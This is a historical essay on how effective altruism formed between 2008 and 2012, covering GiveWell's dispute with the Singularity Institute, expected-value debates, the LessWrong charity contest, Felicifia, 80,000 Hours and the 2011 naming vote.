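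Both sides rejected Pascal's mugging as a justification for the institute's work. Karnofsky said that some people had told him even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify the project, and that he didn't accept this. The staff answered, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." On LessWrong that August, Yudkowsky said he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities, because he thought AI had a large probability of an enormous impact and that people could do something about it. The institute's case therefore depended on fairly high probabilities, which made it bolder than the position its critics often attacked.

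The answer about money disappointed LessWrong readers. One defended it, saying the institute needed cash ready to hire the right people when they appeared and couldn't expand the way a health programme could. Another replied that the institute should then name the people it would have hired.

During the winter drive, a reader recommended the interview to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, by then working for the institute, said that Murray's answers had not represented the institute's positions well and that it had since published a strategic plan. Louie Helm, who had posted the appeal on LessWrong, said that calling it an interview with the institute was a lie, because Murray had only run a student programme. He compared it to questioning a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America.

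Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar, the president, who put him in touch with Murray. Murray reviewed the notes, then asked Karnofsky to send them to Willey and Vassar, who both supplied corrections. Helm said he hadn't known this. Muehlhauser's complaint is easier to accept than Helm's, because the institute's plans had changed during the year, but its leaders had approved the earlier account. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that people from the institute now implied it could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

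### Tallinn, the bomb and the map

The staff had told Karnofsky that Tallinn once spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and found nobody. Karnofsky thought talking to him might change his mind. They spoke on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who would look for a cure even if it wasn't the ideal time to start. In the transcript published by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he described the work as trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much, because there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and the actions that looked like defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. In Karnofsky's version of the analogy, there was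 a bomb but nobody understood bombs, so trying to prepare advice for the bomb squad would be a waste of effort.

Tallinn's high estimate counters the charge of Pascal's mugging only as it applies to the danger. It doesn't address Amodei's doubt about whether present work would help. Less than four months after his own matching drive ended, Tallinn said that the institute's most important contribution by far had been to point out the problem, and that it seemed to have "enough funding for what they're doing now".

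Karnofsky and Tallinn continued discussing by email whether a very intelligent AI would have to act in the world at all. Karnofsky imagined one that worked like Google Maps. It would display a plan for reaching the user's stated goal, which the user could change or ignore, but it wouldn't carry out the plan itself. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a simple program that repeatedly asked for the best next step and carried it out. Karnofsky was more worried about a person using the system to take power, and he thought research on Friendliness would do little to prevent that. Tallinn agreed that the research wouldn't help much by that stage, but said it might help someone build a Friendly AI first.

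Karnofsky also doubted that an AI would improve itself by trial and error. He argued that people had written the best chess programs by working out the right algorithms, not by giving a machine the rules and letting it teach itself. That was a fair description of chess in 2011, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game from the rules alone.

After the interview, Karnofsky thought that he and Tallinn disagreed mainly about philosophy and how people would use AI, and much less about computer science. The LessWrong thread *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* quotes him as saying that one of the main differences was how to handle uncertainty and low probabilities. Three months later he set out his own approach to these.

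### Why a high estimate is not enough

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argued against choosing charities by multiplying rough guesses together and treating the result as the expected value. Karnofsky's targets included Giving What We Can as well as supporters of existential risk charities. MacAskill had argued in 2010 that the charity Deworm the World would be an excellent choice even if the 26% of its budget not spent on deworming programmes were wasted. Allowing for that waste raises the published cost estimate from $3.40 to only $4.60 per DALY. But this adjustment doesn't correct errors in the published figure itself, which GiveWell later found was nearly a hundred times too low.

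Karnofsky explained his alternative with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky used a formula that Amodei had worked out, with the same weighting by precision that he applied again that November. A donor starts with a prior, meaning a belief about how much good a donation is likely to do before seeing the new estimate. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. The adjusted value is then:

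(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose a typical donation does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a donation to a particular charity would do 100 units.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight given to the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 2 |
| 100 | about 0.01% | about 1.01 |

When the estimate is as rough as in the last row, the donor learns almost nothing from it.

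Karnofsky then applied the formula to the mugger, with the same assumptions that gave X/(1 + X²) in his November model. Someone who thinks the claim has a 0.01% chance of being true will value a promise of a million units at 100, and larger promises even more. Under the formula, the same promise is worth about one millionth of a unit, and larger promises are worth less. A discount that looks very cautious can therefore be far too small. Karnofsky did not want donors to run these calculations, because nobody knew the right prior for charities. He trusted his intuitions more than the formula, which he offered mainly to explain them.

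Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, and said Giving What We Can had done so informally since before its launch. He thought Karnofsky had confused whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Amodei answered that expected value could be the right goal and still be a bad working method, just as physics is true of everything but is often no help in economics. Karnofsky doubted that Ord really agreed with him, since Giving What We Can's ranking of charities seemed to follow the published estimates exactly.

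The choice of prior matters a great deal. David Barry, a reader with no ties to either group, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differed in cost by a factor of 10,000, the typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If they differed by only a factor of ten, the cost would be about $260.

Yudkowsky objected to a chart in the post that had the same problem as the first row of the table. A prior centred on 1 and an estimate of 100, each with a standard deviation of 1, combine to give 50.5, a value that is practically impossible under either. Anyone who gets this result should conclude that one of the inputs is wrong.

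Shulman, who had already used vaccination to argue against using a bell curve as the prior, also argued that it led to an absurd conclusion. A few million dollars a year had paid for astronomers to find and track 90% of the asteroids large enough to cause a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a vast future, that money did an enormous amount of good. But a bell-curve prior rules out any donation doing that much good. A donor who trusted the prior would have to conclude, without looking at any evidence about the future, that humanity would almost certainly die out or stagnate.

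Kaas analysed the asteroid case using an impact rate of about one in 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. He put the cost of ruling out an impact at roughly $100 million, or about $10,000 for each life saved among people now living. That is less cost-effective than good international aid, which he put at $1,000 per life. Asteroid protection becomes competitive if humanity's whole future is worth ten times as much as everyone alive today, and many people would value it far more highly. He also warned that an honest estimate may already include the estimator's scepticism, so adjusting it again could count the same doubts twice.

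The disagreement is about how quickly the probability of an effect falls as its size grows. If an effect ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, bigger claims add less to the expected value, but if it is only five times less likely, they add more. Under a normal prior, the probability falls fast enough that bigger claims add less, which is why Shulman and Kaas wanted a prior with fatter tails. Their examples show that preventing extinction can be a very good use of money. But astronomers know how often asteroids hit the Earth and can count the ones they have found. The institute had no comparable evidence to show donors, so Karnofsky's demand for better evidence holds even without a normal prior.

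### The critique of May 2012

By 2012 GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, a project that could consider any cause, including the institute's. On 11 May, Karnofsky (2012) published his full assessment of the institute on LessWrong, titled *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, and did not recommend the institute. He wrote that its claims were wrong or badly argued, that its work might even raise the risk from AI, and that its record gave little reason to trust its staff with the task. He argued that an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous if its designers had made a mistake. A "tool" like the one he had described to Tallinn seemed safer to him than an "agent" that acted by itself, and he thought the institute had ignored the difference. He again rejected the argument that a small chance of success was enough, and noted that the institute's own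 representatives rejected it too.

In his first comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, said that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially about how well the institute had been run, or ones it had never answered clearly in writing. He said it was making comprehensive changes. In a longer reply, he agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added that it might prove too hard for anyone. But he thought that not trying was worse, because other people would build an unfriendly AI. He argued that tool AIs also had hidden dangers, and that making them safe would take the same kind of expert as Friendly AI. He put AI ahead of other existential risks because a Friendly AI could prevent the other disasters, while preventing a biotechnology disaster would only buy time until the next threat.

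Karnofsky later came to see AI risk as one of the most important causes, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell Labs, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016.

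## How the groups met, and whether they were one movement

In late 2010 Roko Mijic, a LessWrong member, was arguing with a friend in management consultancy who was thinking of moving into eco-tourism to make the world a better place. Mijic wanted to send him an article on why that might be a poor way to do it but couldn't find one, so he asked other LessWrong readers to write one. A reader called jsalvatier offered $100 for the best attempt.

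Entries had to be under 1,800 words and free of LessWrong jargon. Mijic wanted them to explain that charity should do as much expected good as possible with the money or time available, and that ranking charities by their overheads was silly. He also wanted them to explain that people who take a job at a charity mostly displace another applicant, so they would usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating. The contest therefore combined GiveWell's subject with Tomasik's career advice. Mijic also hoped it would persuade charitable people to spend more time on rationality, which was LessWrong's purpose.

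Scott Alexander's *Efficient Charity* (2010) compares giving to packing for an Arctic expedition on a small budget, where money spent on a handmade scarf can't also buy a warm coat. His main example is a campaign in which 11,000 British donors gave £550,000 to keep a painting, *The Blue Rigi*, in a UK museum. He estimates that the same money spent on sanitation in African villages would have saved about 1,200 lives, or one for every £460. He also imagines a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and takes an hour off to pick up litter on a beach. If she worked that hour instead, she could pay a hundred people $10 each to do it.

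Jonah Sinick's entry, also called *Efficient Charity* (2010), used the accounts of the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The foundation had spent about $204 million in a year on 13,471 wishes, an average of $15,134 each, and four in ten wishes were trips to Walt Disney World. At $545 per life, the estimate GiveWell later stopped trusting, the money spent on an average wish would save 27 infants through VillageReach. Even if the true cost per life were ten times higher, the money would save two or three.

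Mijic declared Alexander and Sinick joint winners and asked jsalvatier to split the prize, though Kaufman remembers Alexander as the winner. Mijic also asked the winners not to give the money to charity, and suggested ice cream instead, because prizes would motivate people less if winners were expected to give them away.

Sinick's essay also shows how closely the groups were already connected. He disclosed that he had volunteered for GiveWell, and he referred readers to GiveWell and Giving What We Can. In footnotes, he recommended Tomasik on earning to give and Yudkowsky on separating gifts that feel good from gifts that do good. Karnofsky joined the discussion of Alexander's essay, introducing himself as a "frequent Less Wrong reader", and noted how much of the essay overlapped with GiveWell's writing. He also answered a commenter who doubted GiveWell's motives, and the commenter wished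 him well.

### From Felicifia to 80,000 Hours

By the time of the contest, members of Felicifia had been debating earning to give for most of a year. EA Forum's *Felicifia* lists earning to give, wild animal welfare and whether to donate now or later among the ideas discussed on Felicifia that later became central to effective altruism. Anthis, then in high school and posting as WeAreNow, had started *Utilitarian careers?*, one of the longest threads. Sasha Cooper recommended Tomasik's essay, written under the name Alan Dawrst, and added that people like Toby Ord were making it easier to identify the best causes to fund.

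A member called utilitymonster suggested that people should earn money to donate if a donor could pay for more persuaders than the number of donors a persuader could recruit, and should otherwise work on persuading others. They should choose research only if they would do it better than anyone whom donors could hire or persuaders could recruit. Utilitymonster suspected that a career in finance would do the most good.

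Tomasik questioned the usual advice to do what you're good at. He argued that someone who packed meat one and a half times as well as anybody else would still earn far less than a bad investment banker, so a talent for meatpacking was a poor reason to make a career of it. Pablo Stafforini, another member, said he would probably have gone into finance if he had thought about this early enough, and that becoming a philosopher had been a mistake.

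Cooper was more cautious. He argued that a high salary does little for charity if the earner loses interest and leaves, and that people who enjoy their work may give away more of their income. He also thought that telling newcomers that ethics required long hours in a bank could put them off. But he conceded that it was easier to move from a lucrative career to a less lucrative one than the reverse.

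80,000 Hours turned this debate into public advice. According to Gleiberman, the founders chose the name after a discussion on Felicifia, dropping "High Impact Careers" at the last minute. The LessWrong notice of November 2011 described the site as telling people that they could do more good as a banker or entrepreneur than as an aid worker. A member of the project's web team asked LessWrong readers for criticism because the two groups seemed to share many interests. A reader who was about to choose a degree asked whether banking was really the best option. Someone suggested a Skype call with Carl Shulman, one of the experts behind the project, but the reader couldn't find a way to contact him after several searches.

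Shulman was one of several people who belonged to more than one group or took part in its discussions:

| Person | Where they were active before 2012 |
|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Felicifia, Giving What We Can, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Nick Beckstead | LessWrong, GiveWell's blog comments, the first US chapter of Giving What We Can |
| Carl Shulman | Felicifia, LessWrong, GiveWell's blog comments, 80,000 Hours |
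| Jonah Sinick | LessWrong, GiveWell |

Friendships helped connect the groups. In *a personal history of involvement with effective altruism*, Sinick writes that Tomasik, a college friend, told him about GiveWell in 2007, but its website had too little on it to hold his attention. Dario Amodei, a friend from high school, recommended it again in 2009. In early 2010 Tomasik sent him some of Alexander's LessWrong posts, and through that forum Sinick met Beckstead, Shulman, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser. He dates his volunteering for GiveWell to 2011, although he had already mentioned it in his contest entry in December 2010.

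The groups did not always learn about each other quickly. In an exchange from early 2009, linked in a comment on *When Did EA Start?*, Salamon explained GiveWell to Yudkowsky, more than a year after Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had begun running it full-time.

### The vote of December 2011

The Oxford groups needed a name for two practical reasons. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to employ staff, so they planned to register a single charity covering both, with the working title "High Impact Alliance". They also wanted a word for the kind of person they were trying to recruit. On 13 October 2011 MacAskill wrote to the careers team that they needed a name for someone who pursued a high-impact life. He wrote that "'do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks". The longer version, "super-hardcore do-gooder", was a joke.

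After some brainstorming, an organiser called Tom emailed three lists of words and asked everyone to combine them into up to three names. One list had nine words for a person, including "altruist", "utilitarian" and the invented "benetarian". Another had nine adjectives, including "hardcore", "rational", "optimal" and "effective", and the third had seven words for an organisation.

Michelle Hutchinson of Giving What We Can preferred "rational altruism", and people from Leverage Research, a new American group, favoured "strategic altruism". MacAskill argued for "effective altruism". The name "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly, with "Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism" second. According to MacAskill, nobody felt strongly enough to mind losing.

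MacAskill has given two dates for the vote. In 2014, after going through his old emails, he dated it to 5 December 2011, but he wasn't sure that his list of voters was complete. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) gives 3 December and names all seventeen voters. Tom's undated email asked for suggestions by nine o'clock on Sunday evening, after which he would send out a shortlist. The 2014 account fits that timetable slightly better, because 5 December was a Monday and 3 December a Saturday.

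The seventeen voters included Ord, MacAskill, Todd, Hutchinson, Beckstead and Mark Lee of Leverage, who had helped found Giving What We Can's first American chapter. At least four of the seventeen had been active on Felicifia, going by the list of members in Anthis. Karnofsky, Hassenfeld, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Singer did not vote. The voters were naming an Oxford charity, and MacAskill did not expect the public to hear much about it. He thought "effective altruism" was too abstract an idea to catch on, though Lee and his colleague Geoff Anders disagreed. GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a while afterwards.

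### Separate groups that converged, or an Oxford movement

Kaufman argues in *When Did EA Start?* that the movement formed between the beginning of 2008 and 2012, with no single moment when it began. He gives little weight to the dates when organisations were founded, because the oldest ones only later became part of the movement. He looks instead at when people started gathering around the ideas. He sees early signs of this on Felicifia in 2009 and much clearer ones in the LessWrong contest, where people worked together to spread shared ideas. Anthis also describes at least four overlapping communities converging between 2008 and 2012.

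The best evidence for convergence is that people reached similar ideas without learning them from each other. In 2008 Edward Miller, a Felicifia member, proposed judging causes by their "utility, attainability and obscurity". Four years later Karnofsky wrote about importance, tractability and neglectedness, which are nearly the same three tests. A commenter on Kaufman's post was about 90% confident that Karnofsky had never seen Miller's version. The case for convergence is also stronger because GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and Giving What We Can had different founders and started out with different aims.

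It is easier to explain why the groups ended up with a common name and organisations to promote it if the movement began in Oxford. Convergence doesn't explain this. MacAskill's *getting inspired by cost effective giving* starts with his first meeting with Ord, in an Oxford college garden in May 2009. MacAskill had found that nearly all his philosophical colleagues agreed with Singer's arguments but none lived by them. Ord wrote on his website that he gave "the required amount", and MacAskill was sceptical until they met. Within three years the two had helped to found a pledge society, a careers service and a charity that employed staff for both.

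The philosopher David Edmonds tells a similar story in *Death in a Shallow Pond* (2025), a book about Singer's drowning child thought experiment that Neri, in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, calls the biography of an idea. In an interview for The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, Edmonds says that Ord and MacAskill read Singer's article, found it totally compelling, and "effective altruism was born". He says the movement was "entirely focused on development" at first and took up animals and existential risk later.

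The Oxford version is strongest on names and institutions but weaker on the years before 2009, when GiveWell was already publishing research and Felicifia's members were discussing where to give. Muehlhauser objected when the Centre for Effective Altruism later claimed that the movement had grown mainly out of Giving What We Can. The LessWrong contest supports his objection, because its organiser had set out most of the argument for 80,000 Hours a year before the vote, without any of the Oxford founders.

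### The claim of the Singularity writers

When MacAskill published his account of the vote, a commenter accused him of being unfair to the Singularity Institute, because Yudkowsky had used the phrase first and Ord read Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky was proud to have used the words once, but thought that saying he had coined the term might give him too much credit, since the Oxford group had chosen it through a more careful process.

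A better argument for the Singularity writers, which doesn't depend on the name, is that they were comparing the good done per dollar before GiveWell existed. Gleiberman cites documents from 2002, including one by the institute, that presented its goals as the best use of charitable money in lives saved or improved per dollar. In 2006, Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with introducing him to global health statistics, was making a similar case for reducing existential risk.

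In its early appeals, the institute was mostly defending a cause it had already chosen. GiveWell and Giving What We Can started by asking which charities to support, and were prepared to drop one when the evidence changed. If the movement consists of people who ask that question, the institute's appeals contributed an important argument to it but didn't start it.

### A public message and an inner one

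Gleiberman argues that effective altruism had two messages from the beginning, rather than starting with poverty and drifting towards AI. The public and new recruits heard about helping the world's poor, while the leaders and the most committed members cared more about AI, existential risk and the far future. Phrases such as "doing good" could refer to either, so people who came to help the poor could be led gradually to the other causes.

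Her sources are almost 5,000 documents, mainly from websites and forums. She interviewed nobody, because she expected members to be less candid with outsiders than they were online. For the early years, her evidence is mostly about individuals:

- Ord was working with Nick Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo.
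- Shulman set out an agenda on Felicifia in 2007 that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to the movement's later focus on the far future.
- Beckstead talked to the press about global poverty in 2010 and 2011 while he was writing a doctoral thesis on existential risk.
- MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that the arguments about existential risk often convinced them later.

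Other records support much of this. The University of Oxford's *Giving What We Can*, a case study of the society's influence, confirms that Ord was a research associate of Bostrom's institute from 2006. He held the same position at a centre for practical ethics, so his post at the institute doesn't show which subject mattered more to him. Edmonds's phrase "entirely focused on development" accurately describes the pledge Ord wrote for Giving What We Can, but not Ord's own interests.

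A remark under Sinick's contest entry comes close to the strategy that Gleiberman describes. One reader asked why anyone should pay for vaccinations when public goods such as Wikipedia could help far more people. Another agreed that public goods were more effective but said that they were hard to analyse, and gave existential risk as an example. "We just want a nice simple case to get people started on," the commenter added. That was one person's opinion, but people who weren't leaders could also see that poverty made an easier introduction.

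It is harder to show that the leaders planned this. Of the guides Gleiberman lists on how to talk to outsiders, the ones with dates are from 2015 or later, except for a 2012 starter pack for Giving What We Can chapters. The document she cites for the term "public-facing" is from 2017. The interest in existential risk was not secret either. The Felicifia thread *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* ranked causes using a public spreadsheet, and Beckstead had argued for reducing existential risk in 2010 on GiveWell's blog, where any donor could read it.

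Gleiberman could reply that she would expect to find the inner message on forums like these, and that she herself describes it as "hidden in plain sight". She could say the same of MacAskill's first post on LessWrong, *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* (2012). He told readers that Giving What We Can was only about poverty, while 80,000 Hours was open to any cause that might have a high impact. In a survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours that May, 61% (about sixteen people) planned to give to poverty and 34% (about nine) to existential risk. In the comments on his post, he wrote that existential risk dwarfed poverty for anyone who took the arguments seriously.

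Where the money went is harder to reconcile with her account. By March 2012 Giving What We Can had moved $1.7 million to recommended development charities, and its members had pledged another $68 million. One commenter who thought existential risk was the most valuable cause hesitated to support either organisation because most of the money the two raised went to poverty or animal welfare. If Giving What We Can had used poverty only to attract recruits, it would have had little reason to make them pledge a tenth of their income for life to fighting it.

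GiveWell fits her account worst. It used cost mainly as a threshold, though she writes that it ranked charities by lives saved or improved per dollar, as Giving What We Can did. During these years, Karnofsky also publicly told donors why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute. Her argument is much more convincing about some of the people in Oxford than about the groups as a whole.

One reader commenting on *When Did EA Start?* suggested that the shift towards the far future was less deliberate. In his account, people began without a fixed cause, argued about which was best, and gradually changed their focus as they saw practical ways to influence the far future. He admitted he might be projecting his own change of mind, which took from 2011 to 2022.

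Members of the groups were still wary of each other after the vote. In June 2012, Anthis, again writing as WeAreNow (2012), announced a network of student groups in the Felicifia post *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network*. Cooper liked the project but relayed a criticism that LessWrong members so outnumbered all the other "EA groups" that they might dominate any joint network and scare off newcomers and people who didn't think existential risk was the best focus. Ruairí Donnelly, who would start the "Effective Altruists" Facebook group that November, had the same worry and asked whether the network would consider charities for animals. Anthis replied that members had a wide range of interests and that LessWrong had not taken over.
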